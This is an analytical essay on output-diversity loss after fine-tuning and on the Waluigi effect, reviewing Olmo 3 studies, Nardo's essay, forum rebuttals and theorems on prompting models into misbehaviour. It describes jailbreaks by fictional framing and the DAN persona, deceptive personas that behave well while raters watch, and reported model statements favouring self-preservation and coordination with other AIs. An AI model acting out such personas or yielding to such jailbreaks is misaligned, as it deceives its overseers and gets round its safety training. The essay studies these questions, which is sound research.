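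The paper doesn't cite the essay. Its idea of a "virtual author", the author that a text implies, resembles Janus's simulacra, but Hamilton takes it from literary theory. He also writes that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had reported mode collapse in language models "in the literature". Janus had reported it more than a year earlier, though in a forum post, which might not count as literature. Casper and colleagues had also used the term for language models in 2023 and had cited research papers on the effect. Hamilton evidently hadn't come across this earlier work.

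### Thirteen versions of one model

Janus had to guess how OpenAI trained text-davinci-002. Karouzos and colleagues avoided this problem by studying Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the training data and a copy of the model after each stage of training. They compared 13 versions, all with about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), on 15 tasks, including summaries, programming, mathematics and stories.

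The versions belong to three lines, all of which go back to the same base model.

- **Think.** The developers first fine-tuned the model on about 2.3 million worked solutions, which two other AI models had written. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate rating model. Finally, they used reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check.
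- **Instruct.** This line started from the Think model after its first stage. The developers fine-tuned it on about 2.2 million examples from more varied sources, and then applied DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero.** The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model and skipped the other two stages.

Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt and compared their meanings using embeddings. The researchers who re-tested Janus's examples had tried this approach and abandoned it. Karouzos and colleagues' main measure of variety was the average distance between the embeddings.

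The table shows how much variety each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over all 15 tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93 |

Most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning had little effect on average, and in the Think line it slightly increased variety. This is strong evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always causes mode collapse, but weaker evidence about RLHF, because the reward in these lines didn't come from a model of human ratings. DPO, which, like RLHF, learns from preferences, removed a good deal of variety in the Instruct line.

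The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On a set of school mathematics problems, reinforcement learning in the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's variety. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the reward concentrated the model's probability on the most common correct method.

They conclude that the composition of the training data determines how much variety a model loses. Training on the outputs of only two AI models would likely make answers more uniform. When the developers retrained the Think model on the broader Instruct data, it recovered about 40% of the variety it had lost on a typical task.

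But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data. The Instruct line began with a model that had already collapsed, whereas the Think line began with the base model. The two sets of examples differed in format as well as source. A cleaner test would be to train two copies of the base model in the same way, on data that differed only in how many AI models wrote it.

### Different words, similar stories

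Varied wording can be a misleading sign of diversity. On the story task, the finished Think model used more varied wording than the base model but told more similar stories. The measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the Think model, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Karouzos and colleagues also calculated the effective number of different answers among the 16, which is 1 if all are identical and 16 if all are unrelated. For stories, it fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. These results support the forum commenter who objected to measuring mode collapse by the entropy of the next token, since a model can choose among many words at each step and still produce answers with few distinct ideas.

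GPT-4.1-mini, the OpenAI model used as the judge, rated the narrower models' stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all the base model's variety on this task but won only about half of their comparisons.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone. In a test of following exact instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so most of it was among correct answers. In a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained. A fall in diversity is therefore not always harmful, and measuring it without checking answer quality can exaggerate the problem.

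Users can do little to reverse the narrowing after training. Karouzos and colleagues stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered. This lowered accuracy on hard tasks but restored almost no variety. They also cite a 2025 paper by Verine and colleagues for the finding that changing the temperature can't recover variety lost in training. Janus had observed the same thing, but only for one prompt, the question about bugs.

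### Which stage and which cause?

Researchers have blamed different stages of training for the loss of output diversity. According to Karouzos and colleagues, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found that diversity in story writing dropped most steeply at DPO, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) blamed the reward step for the loss in creative tasks, and Dang and colleagues (2025) blamed supervised fine-tuning for the loss in reasoning tasks.

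The Olmo 3 results help reconcile these findings, because they show that the effect of a training stage depends on what came before it. DPO removed 23 percentage points in the Instruct line but only 4 in the Think line, which had little variety left by then. Studies of the two lines could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether DPO is responsible for the loss, even if both measured it correctly.

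*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on the training objective itself. KL regularisation is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, measured using the KL divergence. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the paper, reinforcement learning with this penalty aims by construction at a distribution with a single peak.

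The formula from Korbak and Perez shows how this can happen. In it, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model gives two answers the same probability and one scores 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so a difference in score too small for a reader to notice can almost eliminate the other answer.

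Giving two correct solutions the same reward doesn't solve the problem, because the formula keeps the base model's ratio between them. If the base model used one 99 times as often as the other, it stays 99 times as likely. The rare solution becomes more likely relative to wrong answers, but not relative to the common solution.

This differs from the explanation in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. Hubinger and colleagues thought that an ideally trained model would give varied outputs and that real models fell short of this ideal. If the ideal is itself narrow, a model can collapse by meeting the training objective exactly. Mode collapse then no longer suggests that the model has departed from the ideal, so it can't support their inference that the model also differs from it in other, hidden ways.

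The mathematics can't explain all of the lost diversity in Olmo 3, because most of it was lost in supervised fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning stage of the Think and Instruct lines also didn't include a KL penalty. The objective and the data are probably both causes, and how much each matters depends on how a developer trains the model.

The text around the prompt may also affect diversity. Yun and colleagues (2025), whom Karouzos and colleagues also cite, found that chat templates reduce it. A chat template is the fixed text that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the assistant. This finding fits Janus's observation that text-davinci-002 chose random numbers more evenly in an imitation Python session than when the same code appeared inside a chat.

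### Elias in the lighthouse

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) shows how similar the stories written by different developers' models have become. The study used 20,000 stories by four recent models, one each from the Allen Institute for AI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, which included names of characters, places and professions. The words were far rarer in contemporary English literature.

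The researchers then looked for the source in the data used to train Olmo 3 after its base stage. Of the 78,958 stories in that data, 3,053 (about 3.9%) contained one of the words. They concluded that the frequency of such stories can't explain why models write so many. They suggested that training models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content may be the cause, but left the question to later work.

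This result appears to conflict with the conclusion that data composition determines the loss of variety. But data can affect a model through more than the frequency of certain words. Training on millions of solutions written by two AI models might make a model's output more uniform in general, so that it repeats one story even if that story was rare in the data.

A small preference in later training could also turn a rare story into a common one. Suppose a model started by using one of the 11 words in 3.9% of its stories. To reach 88.3%, the odds would have to increase about 190-fold. With β = 0.01 in the formula above, this requires an average score advantage of only 0.05. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the 88.3% comes from four models while the 3.9% comes from one model's data. Still, a low frequency in the training data doesn't rule out training as the cause.

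### How the credit moved

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* cites Hamilton when it says that mode collapse is unusually clear in creative writing. Hamilton's paper presents the observation as new and takes the term from research on images.

Other papers cite different sources for the loss of diversity. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites Bai and colleagues for its claim that models trained with RLHF have low-entropy output. Hubinger and colleagues took their example of needless refusals from the same Anthropic group's work on a helpful and harmless assistant. For the general loss of variety, Karouzos and colleagues first cite Kirk and colleagues on summaries, Dang and colleagues on reasoning, and a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues on open-ended writing.

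| Paper | What it says about variety | Whom it credits |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2023 | Models fine-tuned by reinforcement learning often show mode collapse | Janus |
| Casper and colleagues, 2023 | Reinforcement learning makes samples less diverse | Khalifa, Perez, Glaese, Go and their colleagues |
| *RLHF Deciphered*, 2024 | Models with RLHF have low entropy in their output | Bai and colleagues |
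| Hamilton, 2024 | gpt-3.5-turbo writes repetitive stories | Nobody who had studied language models |
| Karouzos and colleagues, 2026 | Later training makes output more uniform | Kirk, Dang, Jiang and their colleagues |
| *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, 2026 | Mode collapse is unusually clear in creative writing | Hamilton |

The change is mostly reasonable. A paper with thousands of samples, a stated method and known training stages is better evidence than a few prompts to a model whose training Janus had misidentified. The earliest papers that Casper and colleagues cite also have a better claim to priority than Janus does. Of these papers, only Hamilton's gives readers a wrong idea of the history.

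The change in sources also made it easier to defend the claim that mode collapse is well understood. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues cited an essay that offered no worked-out explanation. Three years later, Karouzos and colleagues wrote that the "algorithmic causes are well-understood" and cited three technical papers on causes. But their own results suggest that the algorithm is only part of the explanation.

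Several of these papers use the term "mode collapse" without citing Janus's essay, but we can't conclude that they got the term from Janus. The term originally described a failure in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network may find a few kinds of image that fool the second and produce little else. Janus and Hamilton separately borrowed the term from this research, and anyone with a background in machine learning could have done the same.

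Some papers use other terms. Karouzos and colleagues write of "output diversity collapse". *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) uses "default collapse" in its subtitle, and its reference list includes papers on "generative monoculture" and "persona collapse". These terms don't all describe the same measurement, so a paper that reports a "collapse" has to specify whether the words, meaning, opinions or characters became less varied.

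Janus changed sentences in the middle of an answer and found that text-davinci-002 often returned to its original ending. None of these studies tests that observation on a larger scale. Hamilton and Karouzos et al. compared finished texts, which shows how similar the endings are but not how strongly a model tends to return to them after a change. A researcher studying that would still have good reason to cite the essay as the source of a claim to test.

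## The Waluigi essay: its argument and the objection to its central step

Janus used the word "attractor" for an ending that text-davinci-002 kept returning to. In *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo uses it for unwanted characters and argues that they tend to take over a chatbot. Readers found a mistake in this argument, and Nardo accepted much of the correction.

### A claim about training, an example about prompting

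Under Nardo's definition of the Waluigi effect, training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to elicit "the exact opposite" from it. Testing this requires measuring how hard the opposite is to elicit both before and after training.

The LessWrong wiki's definition is looser and requires only that people can easily prompt a model to switch to the opposite personality. A model that had always been easy to switch would meet the wiki's definition but not Nardo's.

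Nardo's main example involves a prompt and no training at all. A user writes a dialogue in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and Bob eagerly agrees, and then has the model continue as Bob. Two characters fit this text. One Bob really hates croissants (the Luigi), and the other loves them and is hiding it from a breakfast tyranny (the Waluigi). According to Nardo, the model's output is a mixture of what the two would say, with each character weighted by Bayes' rule:

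weight after the text ∝ weight before × probability that this character would produce the text

Nardo calls these weights "amplitudes", a term from quantum physics, but they work like ordinary probabilities. A prompt can therefore only rule characters out. To get an honest assistant, the user has to write something that would be unlikely in a text about a dishonest one.

Praising the character in the prompt doesn't achieve this. If a prompt gives a character an IQ of 9,000, the text looks like fiction, and supposed geniuses in bad fiction often make stupid mistakes. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't help, because a novel can open with the same sentence.

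### Why the opposite might be close at hand

Nardo gives three explanations of the effect and regards them as one explanation expressed in different ways.

One of Nardo's explanations for the Waluigi effect is that people write rules where somebody is likely to break them. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that some users want to discuss pink elephants. A model that has learned this pattern would give a violation a higher probability when the rule is in its prompt. This is plausible and would be easy to measure, but Nardo doesn't measure it.

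Another explanation is based on how much information it takes to specify a character. Nardo describes a character as a list of traits, such as "polite" or "deceitful", each with a positive or negative value. Reversing the values takes far less information than specifying the traits. Suppose that picking out one particular assistant from all possible characters takes 20 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about one in a million, and that reversing its values takes 3 more. Specifying the opposite character from scratch then takes 23 bits, a probability of about one in eight million. Once training has made the assistant the default, specifying its opposite takes only the last 3 bits, a probability of one in eight.

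This assumes that training doesn't change how difficult the reversal is, but developers who penalise rude answers are trying to make it more difficult. Nardo first measures the difficulty by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would produce a description of the character, which doesn't depend on what the developers penalised. Nardo then suggests "semiotic complexity" as a better measure, defined as −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the model's own probability for the character. That makes the explanation circular, because saying that the opposite has low semiotic complexity given the assistant just means that the model gives it a high probability, which is what Nardo set out to explain.

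Starting from a polite assistant would also do little to make a familiar trait like rudeness easier to produce, because a base model has already learned from a great deal of rude text.

The last explanation is that stories pair heroes with villains. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and want a family, while Cruella De Vil hates dogs and wants fur. A reader who has met the couple can guess what the villain will be like by reversing their traits, and a language model can do the same. But Cruella is a separate character, so her example doesn't explain why a chatbot itself would go bad. For that, Nardo needs stories in which the hero was secretly a villain, and those are less common than stories with a villain.

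### The argument that Waluigi wins

Nardo then conjectures that the bad characters are attractor states, arguing that a line of dialogue can rule out Luigi but not Waluigi. Luigi would never praise croissants, so a single line of praise removes him from the mixture for good. No polite line can remove Waluigi, because he is pretending to be Luigi and would say it too. Each new line also carries some risk of exposing Waluigi, so Nardo concludes that the model will eventually collapse into him.

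A reader objected that an event with some risk of happening at every step may still never happen, if the risk shrinks quickly enough. Another reader gave an example in which Luigi always says A, Waluigi says A or B with equal probability, and each character starts with a probability of one half.

Every A is twice as likely from Luigi as from Waluigi. After *n* A's in a row, the probability of Waluigi is therefore

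½ · (½)ⁿ / [½ + ½ · (½)ⁿ] = 1/(1 + 2ⁿ)

and the chance that the next output is B is half of that.

| A's in a row | Probability of Waluigi | Chance that the next output is B | Chance that a conversation has produced a B by this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 25% |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 37.5% |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 43.75% |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1/2050 | 49.95% |

The chance of never seeing B is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step: 3/4 × 5/6 × 9/10 × 17/18 × … This product approaches one half and never goes below it. B therefore appears in half of all conversations, which matches the initial probability that the character was Waluigi.

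Nardo is right that one bad line can show that the character is Waluigi, while no single good line can show that it is Luigi. But each good line is weak evidence for Luigi, and the evidence adds up, so it is a mistake to give good lines no weight.

The example also shows that a hidden Waluigi would be hard to detect from a model's output. A single character who says B with probability 1/4 at first, 1/6 after one A, 1/10 after two, and so on would produce exactly the same conversations. In the comments, Nardo acknowledges that a model's output can be split into characters in more than one way, which could make simulator theory "ill-defined, arbitrary, or trivial". Nardo was working on possible solutions.

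### What limited memory changes

Other readers defended the conjecture by pointing out that a model can only take into account a limited amount of text, its context window. Older evidence for Luigi drops out of the window, so evidence for him can't accumulate forever.

Suppose the window holds ten steps. It then contains at most ten A's, however long the good behaviour has lasted, so the probability of Waluigi never falls below 1/1025 and the chance of B at each step never falls below 1/2050. Half of all conversations produce a B in about the first ten steps. Of the rest, half produce one within another 1,420 steps, and more than 99% within 10,000.

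The reply also requires Waluigi to keep saying B once he has said it, an assumption that the reader who proposed the reply stated openly. Otherwise the model could produce ten A's by chance, the B would drop out of the context window, and Luigi would return.

A window of ten steps is very short. With 20 steps, the chance of B falls to about one in two million at each step, and with 100 steps the wait would be longer than any conversation. One reader remarked that Waluigis seemed to appear sooner than GPT-3's window would explain. Another had never seen it happen and suspected that people had picked out the quick examples.

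But Nardo's answer to the original objection strengthens the reply. Nardo argued that training would already have eliminated any Waluigi who says B half the time, leaving only those who hide well. The next table assumes GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens, with each token counted as a step and the two characters again equally likely at the start.

| How often Waluigi says B | Probability of Waluigi after 2,048 A's | Chance of B at each later step |
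|---|---|---|
| Half the time | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 870 million | 1 in 87 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 1 in 8,800 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 45% | 1 in 22,000 |

A character who slips about once per window is therefore the most dangerous in this example. He slips too rarely for the model to rule him out, but he still slips fairly soon. A longer window would rule him out too, because after 100,000 good tokens, a character who slips once in 1,000 would have almost no weight left.

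The starting probability matters just as much. If Waluigi's starting probability is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2, the risk falls from 1 in 8,800 to about 1 in 7.8 million. Nobody in the discussion had an estimate of the starting probability for a real model, so the arithmetic can't show whether the conjecture holds in practice.

Nardo agreed that a limited window favours Waluigi but withdrew the stronger claim, writing that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable". A model can also get stuck in other ways, such as by repeating one word endlessly. Nardo also wondered whether "attractor" was the wrong term, and explained the intended meaning, which was that Luigi's weight can only grow slowly while Waluigi's can jump to 100% in a single token.

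Nardo's follow-up of 20 March 2023, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, describes the model as a finite-state Markov chain, a system with a limited number of states in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. The state is the text in the model's context window. There are so many possible states that specifying one takes 9,628 digits.

This description shows why it is more useful to ask how often the model is rude than whether Waluigi will *eventually* appear. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so if it samples at an ordinary temperature for long enough, it will produce every possible text, polite and rude alike, and return to each of them. If it turns rude with probability *a* at each step and turns polite again with probability *b*, the long-run share of rude behaviour is *a*/(*a* + *b*). With *a* at 1/2050, that share is 99.8%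 if the chance of recovery at each step is one in a million, but only about 5% if it is one in a hundred.

Readers disagreed about how likely recovery is. One pointed out that gruff characters with a heart of gold are common in fiction, and suggested that a user could bring back the polite Sydney by treating its hostility as an act put on for its creators. Nardo replied that such double agents probably have little weight and would still be deceptive and give out forbidden information.

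### Bing's transcripts and the author's jailbreak

The Bing transcripts, Nardo's main evidence for the conjecture, show that a fine-tuned chatbot could turn hostile and stay hostile for the rest of a conversation.

The collected conversations don't show how often Bing turned hostile. Suppose that 10,000 people chat with Bing and it turns hostile to 100 of them. Those 100 have something worth posting, but the collection leaves out the other 9,900 conversations, along with any in which Bing was briefly rude and then apologised. The conjecture predicts that longer conversations are more likely to go bad, so testing it would require a random sample of conversations of different lengths.

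The rudeness may also have lasted for a simpler reason. A model trained to continue text tends to keep its style consistent, and a rude reply stays in the context window as part of the text the model is continuing. One could test whether rudeness lasts longer than politeness by instructing a chatbot to be rude, getting it to say something friendly, and seeing how long the friendliness lasts.

Nardo also reports a successful jailbreak, written and tested on 2 March 2023. It treats the chatbot the way characters in fiction treat a rebel, so that rebellious behaviour becomes the natural continuation of the story. The model produced pseudo-scientific claims that OpenAI had tried hard to filter. Nardo calls the technique's effectiveness good evidence that simulator theory explains the Waluigi effect.

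It is some evidence that a fictional setting can get a model past its safety training. But the definition requires that training made the forbidden output *easier* to get, and it isn't evidence of that. A base model has no safety training to get past. If users need an elaborate story to get something from the trained model that the base model would have written without one, then training has made that output harder to get. One reader made a similar point, citing ChatGPT as a case where fine-tuning seemed to make a model more resistant to such attacks. The reader also thought Nardo should write down predictions in advance and then test base and fine-tuned models blind.

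Another reader tried the technique on ChatGPT, which answered a question about a minor crime, with a warning, but refused a more sensitive request. Nardo thought the second part of the reader's story was less convincing as fiction, but added, "I might be overfitting here." That worry is justified, because if a success supports the theory and a failure only means the story was badly written, no jailbreak attempt can count against it.

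### Does RLHF remove Waluigi?

Nardo argues that RLHF can't eliminate a Waluigi that behaves well whenever raters are watching, because that Waluigi gets the same scores as Luigi. Nardo also says that RLHF may be making chatbots worse, and concludes that if the theory is correct, RLHF is an "irreparably inadequate" solution to alignment.

In a reader's example, Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser, the open villain of the Nintendo games, each begin with a probability of one third. RLHF removes Bowser, who misbehaves in front of the raters, and leaves the other two with one half each. Waluigi survives, as Nardo predicted, but he is no more likely relative to Luigi than before, and the total probability of a bad character has fallen from two thirds to one half. Nardo's argument supports the claim that RLHF can fail to remove a perfect deceiver, but not the claim that RLHF makes the problem worse.

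For that to happen, Waluigi would have to become more likely relative to Luigi during training, and one reader asked what could cause this. A defender imagined a population of characters in which the survivors learn to deceive after seeing others punished. The reply was that a model doesn't contain a population of characters who can watch each other. Training adjusts one network, and a character who never appears in the training conversations gets no reward from them.

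One reader proposed a mechanism that doesn't involve characters. A network might behave well when an internal signal is positive and badly when it is negative. If the signal is always positive during training, raters would never see the bad behaviour, so training would never correct it, but an unusual prompt might later make the signal negative.

The reader had checked parts of this idea. A program trained to balance a pole on a cart became incompetent when an extra input moved far from its training value, and in a small version of GPT-2, the right prompt could turn some normally negative signals positive. Another reader objected that incompetence is not the opposite of competence, because a true Waluigi would be skilled at knocking the pole over. Nobody had yet found a complete example in a model trained with RLHF.

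Nardo's experimental evidence is the study by Perez and colleagues that linked RLHF to a stated desire for self-preservation. According to the essay, models also said they were willing to coordinate with other AI systems, and most such tendencies grew with model size and the amount of RLHF. This is the essay's strongest evidence that RLHF can increase unwanted behaviour.

These results fit the Waluigi explanation poorly, however. Wanting to stay switched on isn't the opposite of being helpful, honest or harmless, and a character who wants to go on helping people might express the same wish. The models also stated these wishes openly when asked, while Nardo's deceptive Waluigi survives RLHF by giving the answers that raters want. Their openness could be compatible with Nardo's account if the raters had never asked about such wishes, but then the results would suggest a gap in the training,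 not a hidden character.

Bing is doubtful evidence here too. The essay says harm from RLHF would explain Bing's hostility. But forum readers commonly speculated that Microsoft had used little or no RLHF on Bing. If they were right, that hostility can't be a side effect of RLHF, and more RLHF might have prevented it.

### How one essay passed on another's error

Nardo's remaining support for the claim about RLHF is *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which the Waluigi essay cites as "preliminary evidence from Janus" that RLHF makes a model more likely to fall into an attractor state at each token. A reader objected that the models in Janus's essay had not been trained with RLHF.

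The objection is mostly right, although the over-trained summariser still gives the claim some support. Janus had published the correction more than three months before Nardo's essay. However, Nardo doubted that the two phenomena were similar and said the remark was there for completeness, and the essay would lose little without it.

The error stayed in the essay even though Nardo thanks Janus, who knew about it, for comments. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether Janus read that passage or objected to it. A researcher who cites the Waluigi essay for the claim that RLHF strengthens attractors would pass on the error a second time, possibly without citing Janus.

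Nardo built on *Simulators* and used a name that was already in circulation. According to Know Your Meme, a website that documents internet culture, Janus's Twitter account, @repligate, posted "Waluigi Effect!!" about Bing on 20 February 2023, ten days before Nardo's essay appeared. The next day, the account described DAN, a well-known jailbreak persona, as ChatGPT's shadow self. Nardo developed the idea into an argument, but a paper that cites all three essays for the same view of language models is citing closely connected sources.

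## Mathematical papers on the Waluigi effect

Forum readers checked Nardo's argument with a two-character example and some arithmetic. Two research papers that cite the Waluigi essay prove theorems about models made up of well-behaved and badly behaved parts. These theorems apply to real language models only if the models meet the theorems' assumptions.

### Where the first paper cites Nardo

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) studies how text in a prompt can undo a model's training to behave well. The paper appeared the next year in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024).

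The main text cites Nardo three times. The first citation, shared with a paper by Deshpande and colleagues, is evidence for the statement that people get models to misbehave by having them play a harmful persona. The second is a framing citation that credits Nardo and Jacob Andreas with proposing a superposition of personas as an intuitive explanation.

Wolf and colleagues make the third citation while setting up their mathematics. They write that models show signs of being mixtures of parts that behave differently, and cite Andreas for experiments and Nardo for the idea of superposition. This is a premise citation, because the theorems assume such a mixture. The paper depends little on it, though, because Wolf and colleagues state the assumption explicitly and report their own experiment, in which a model's internal representations of good and bad statements formed separate clusters.

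Jailbreak research cites the essay too: it is in the reference list of *Jailbroken* (2023), by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt.

### A good part and a bad part

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score between −1 (very bad) and +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score is the average over the sentences it might write next. They then split the model in two:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

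P is the probability the model gives to a whole text, P₋ is the badly behaved part, P₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model receives any text. This is Nardo's superposition with the characters sorted into two groups.

Because the split applies to whole texts, the earlier sentences are evidence about which part is writing. After a context *s*, the weight of the bad part is

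αP₋(*s*) / [αP₋(*s*) + (1 − α)P₊(*s*)]

This is Bayes' rule, which Nardo also used. In an invented example, the bad part writes a rude sentence 99% of the time, the good part does so 1% of the time, and the bad part starts with a weight of one in a million. Each rude sentence in the context then multiplies the odds of the bad part by 99.

| Rude sentences in the context | Weight of the bad part | Chance that the next sentence is rude |
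|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 49% | 49% |
| 4 | 99% | 98% |

The first two sentences hardly change the model's behaviour, and the next two change it almost completely. A polite sentence divides the odds by 99, so it cancels out one rude sentence.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The main result, Theorem 1, makes two assumptions about the parts:

- **The bad part stays bad.** Whatever the context, its average score is at most γ, which is a negative number.
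- **The parts stay different.** However much of the bad part's text has come before, the KL divergence of its next sentence from the good part's is more than β on average. In other words, each further sentence favours the bad part by more than β, measured as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

If both hold and α is above zero, then for any small ε there is a context after which the model's score is below γ + ε. The context needs at most this many sentences:

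(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

In the example, γ is −0.98 and β is about 4.5. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives 3.9, so four sentences are enough. This matches the table, where the model's score after four rude sentences is −0.96. If the bad part started with a weight of one in a billion, the formula would give 5.4, so six sentences would be needed. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only two sentences because the length depends on the logarithm of α.

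The proof has two steps. First, text written by the bad part favours that part by more than β per sentence on average, so at least one such text must favour it by that much. Second, once a text favours the bad part strongly enough, that part has nearly all the weight, so the whole model's score is within ε of the bad part's score.

Some common safeguards increase the length of context needed to make the model misbehave, but don't make misbehavior impossible. If a developer generates *n* replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the formula for that length gains a log *n* term, which adds about one sentence in the example when *n* is 100. If the developer puts well-behaved text at the start of every conversation, the required length grows roughly in proportion to that text.

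Wolf and colleagues also consider conversations, in which the model's own replies become part of the context. A well-behaved model will probably start with good replies, which strengthen the good part, so shifting the model takes more text. Forum readers had made the same point against Nardo.

### Does a real model have such a bad part?

The theorem describes how a model would behave if it had this structure, but doesn't show that trained models have it. We can always split a model into two parts, for example by sorting the sources of its training text into two groups, but the parts may not meet the theorem's assumptions.

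A model could ignore its context and make each sentence rude with a probability of 1%. Rudeness would always be possible, but no context would make it more likely. If we sorted this model's texts by whether the first sentence is rude, later sentences in both groups would still be polite 99% of the time, so neither group is a part that stays bad. Real models do respond to context, but they may disregard some of it, or a character may reform halfway through a text. Either could break the assumptions.

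In the abstract, Wolf and colleagues limit their result to their framework, and their proof supports only that limited claim. In the discussion, they write more broadly that they showed "any realistic alignment process on frozen LLMs can be reversed" by a prompt or a conversation.

The theorem's assumptions also exclude Waluigi himself. Nardo's Waluigi pretends to be Luigi, so most of what he writes is good. The theorem requires a negative average score, but the Waluigi in the forum readers' example misbehaves half of the time and averages zero. A Waluigi who hides better scores even higher. The theorem therefore applies to an open villain like Bowser. It also shows only that some context will elicit the villain's behaviour, so it doesn't support Nardo's conjecture that ordinary conversations drift towards Waluigi by themselves.

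Wolf and colleagues tested their theory on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat, an RLHF model. They could not extract a good or a bad part from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the bad part. As the context filled with the copy's text, the chat model's output came to resemble the copy's within a few sentences, as the theory predicts. However, any model that tends to continue a text in the same style would do something similar, even if it were not a mixture of two parts. They used the unmodified chat model as the good part in one experiment and as the whole mixture in another, so neither experiment isolated a component of a real model.

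### Could RLHF make bad behaviour easier to reach?

Nardo defines the Waluigi effect by comparing a model before and after training, which Theorem 1 does not do. Wolf and colleagues come closer to this definition in a conjecture about RLHF. They estimated that β was five times smaller for a base model than for the RLHF model on both behaviours they tried. They suggest that RLHF may make the bad part rarer but also easier to distinguish from the good part.

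Lowering α increases the context length that the formula gives, while raising β reduces it. If RLHF lowers a base model's α from 0.1 to one in a million and raises its β from 1 to 5, then with ε = 0.1 the formula gives 6 sentences before RLHF and 3.5 after it. The bad part becomes 100,000 times rarer, but a shorter context is guaranteed to bring it out.

If this happened in real models, it would be close to what Nardo described. But the formula gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest context that works, so a decrease in that limit after training doesn't prove that the length itself has decreased. Wolf and colleagues leave the question open and also note that base models need little provocation to behave badly, which suggests that RLHF makes bad behaviour harder to reach overall.

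### The effect as an "empirical phenomenon"

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, present a general theory of how a model could be made up of smaller agents. One section and two appendices apply it to the Waluigi effect. They call the effect an "empirical phenomenon", and for this they cite Nardo's essay, an Alignment Forum wiki entry on the effect, and a 2025 newsletter post by Miller with the title *The waluigi effect confirmed?*

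None of these is a research paper, and Lee and colleagues give no figure from any of them. Nardo's essay doesn't compare the same model before and after training. The appendix cites three more sources for the remark that people often elicit the opposite through prompts or role-play: a WIRED article, the position paper by Bereska and Gavves, and a study of persona-based jailbreaks by Shah and colleagues. A jailbreak study would measure the effect only if it compared the same model before and after training.

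Lee and colleagues therefore use Nardo as an evidence citation for the statement that the effect occurs, though the evidence is weak. It is also a test citation, because they go on to formalise the claim. Their theorem would be just as valid if nobody had observed the effect, but readers would have less reason to care about it.

### Multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them

Lee and colleagues treat each component of a model as an agent that prefers the outcomes to which it gives high probability. They combine the components in a logarithmic pool, or log-pool:

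P(*o*) = (1/Z) · P₁(*o*)^*w*₁ · P₂(*o*)^*w*₂ · …

Here *o* is an outcome, such as the next token. The weights *w* add up to one, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities do too. Nardo's superposition and the split by Wolf and colleagues are weighted averages instead. The two methods can give very different results, as in this invented example with two equally weighted components.

| Outcome | Friendly component | Hostile component | Average | Log-pool |
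|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind reply | 80% | 1% | 40.5% | 24% |
| Bland reply | 19% | 19% | 19% | 52% |
| Hostile reply | 1% | 80% | 40.5% | 24% |

In an average, one character writes the text and we don't know which. In a log-pool, every component influences every choice, so an outcome to which all of them give a moderate probability is more likely than one to which any of them gives a very low probability. Lee and colleagues chose the log-pool partly because they want compositions from which every component benefits. They prove that this is impossible with averages and possible with log-pools when there are at least three outcomes. Because they use log-pools, their theorem is about a different structure from the one in Nardo's essay.

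### What must give way when Luigi gets stronger

Theorem 69, which appears in the main text as Theorem 19, is about changing the weights in a log-pool. It describes each component *i* by a profile:

*v*ᵢ(*o*) = log Pᵢ(*o*) − (the average of log Pᵢ under P)

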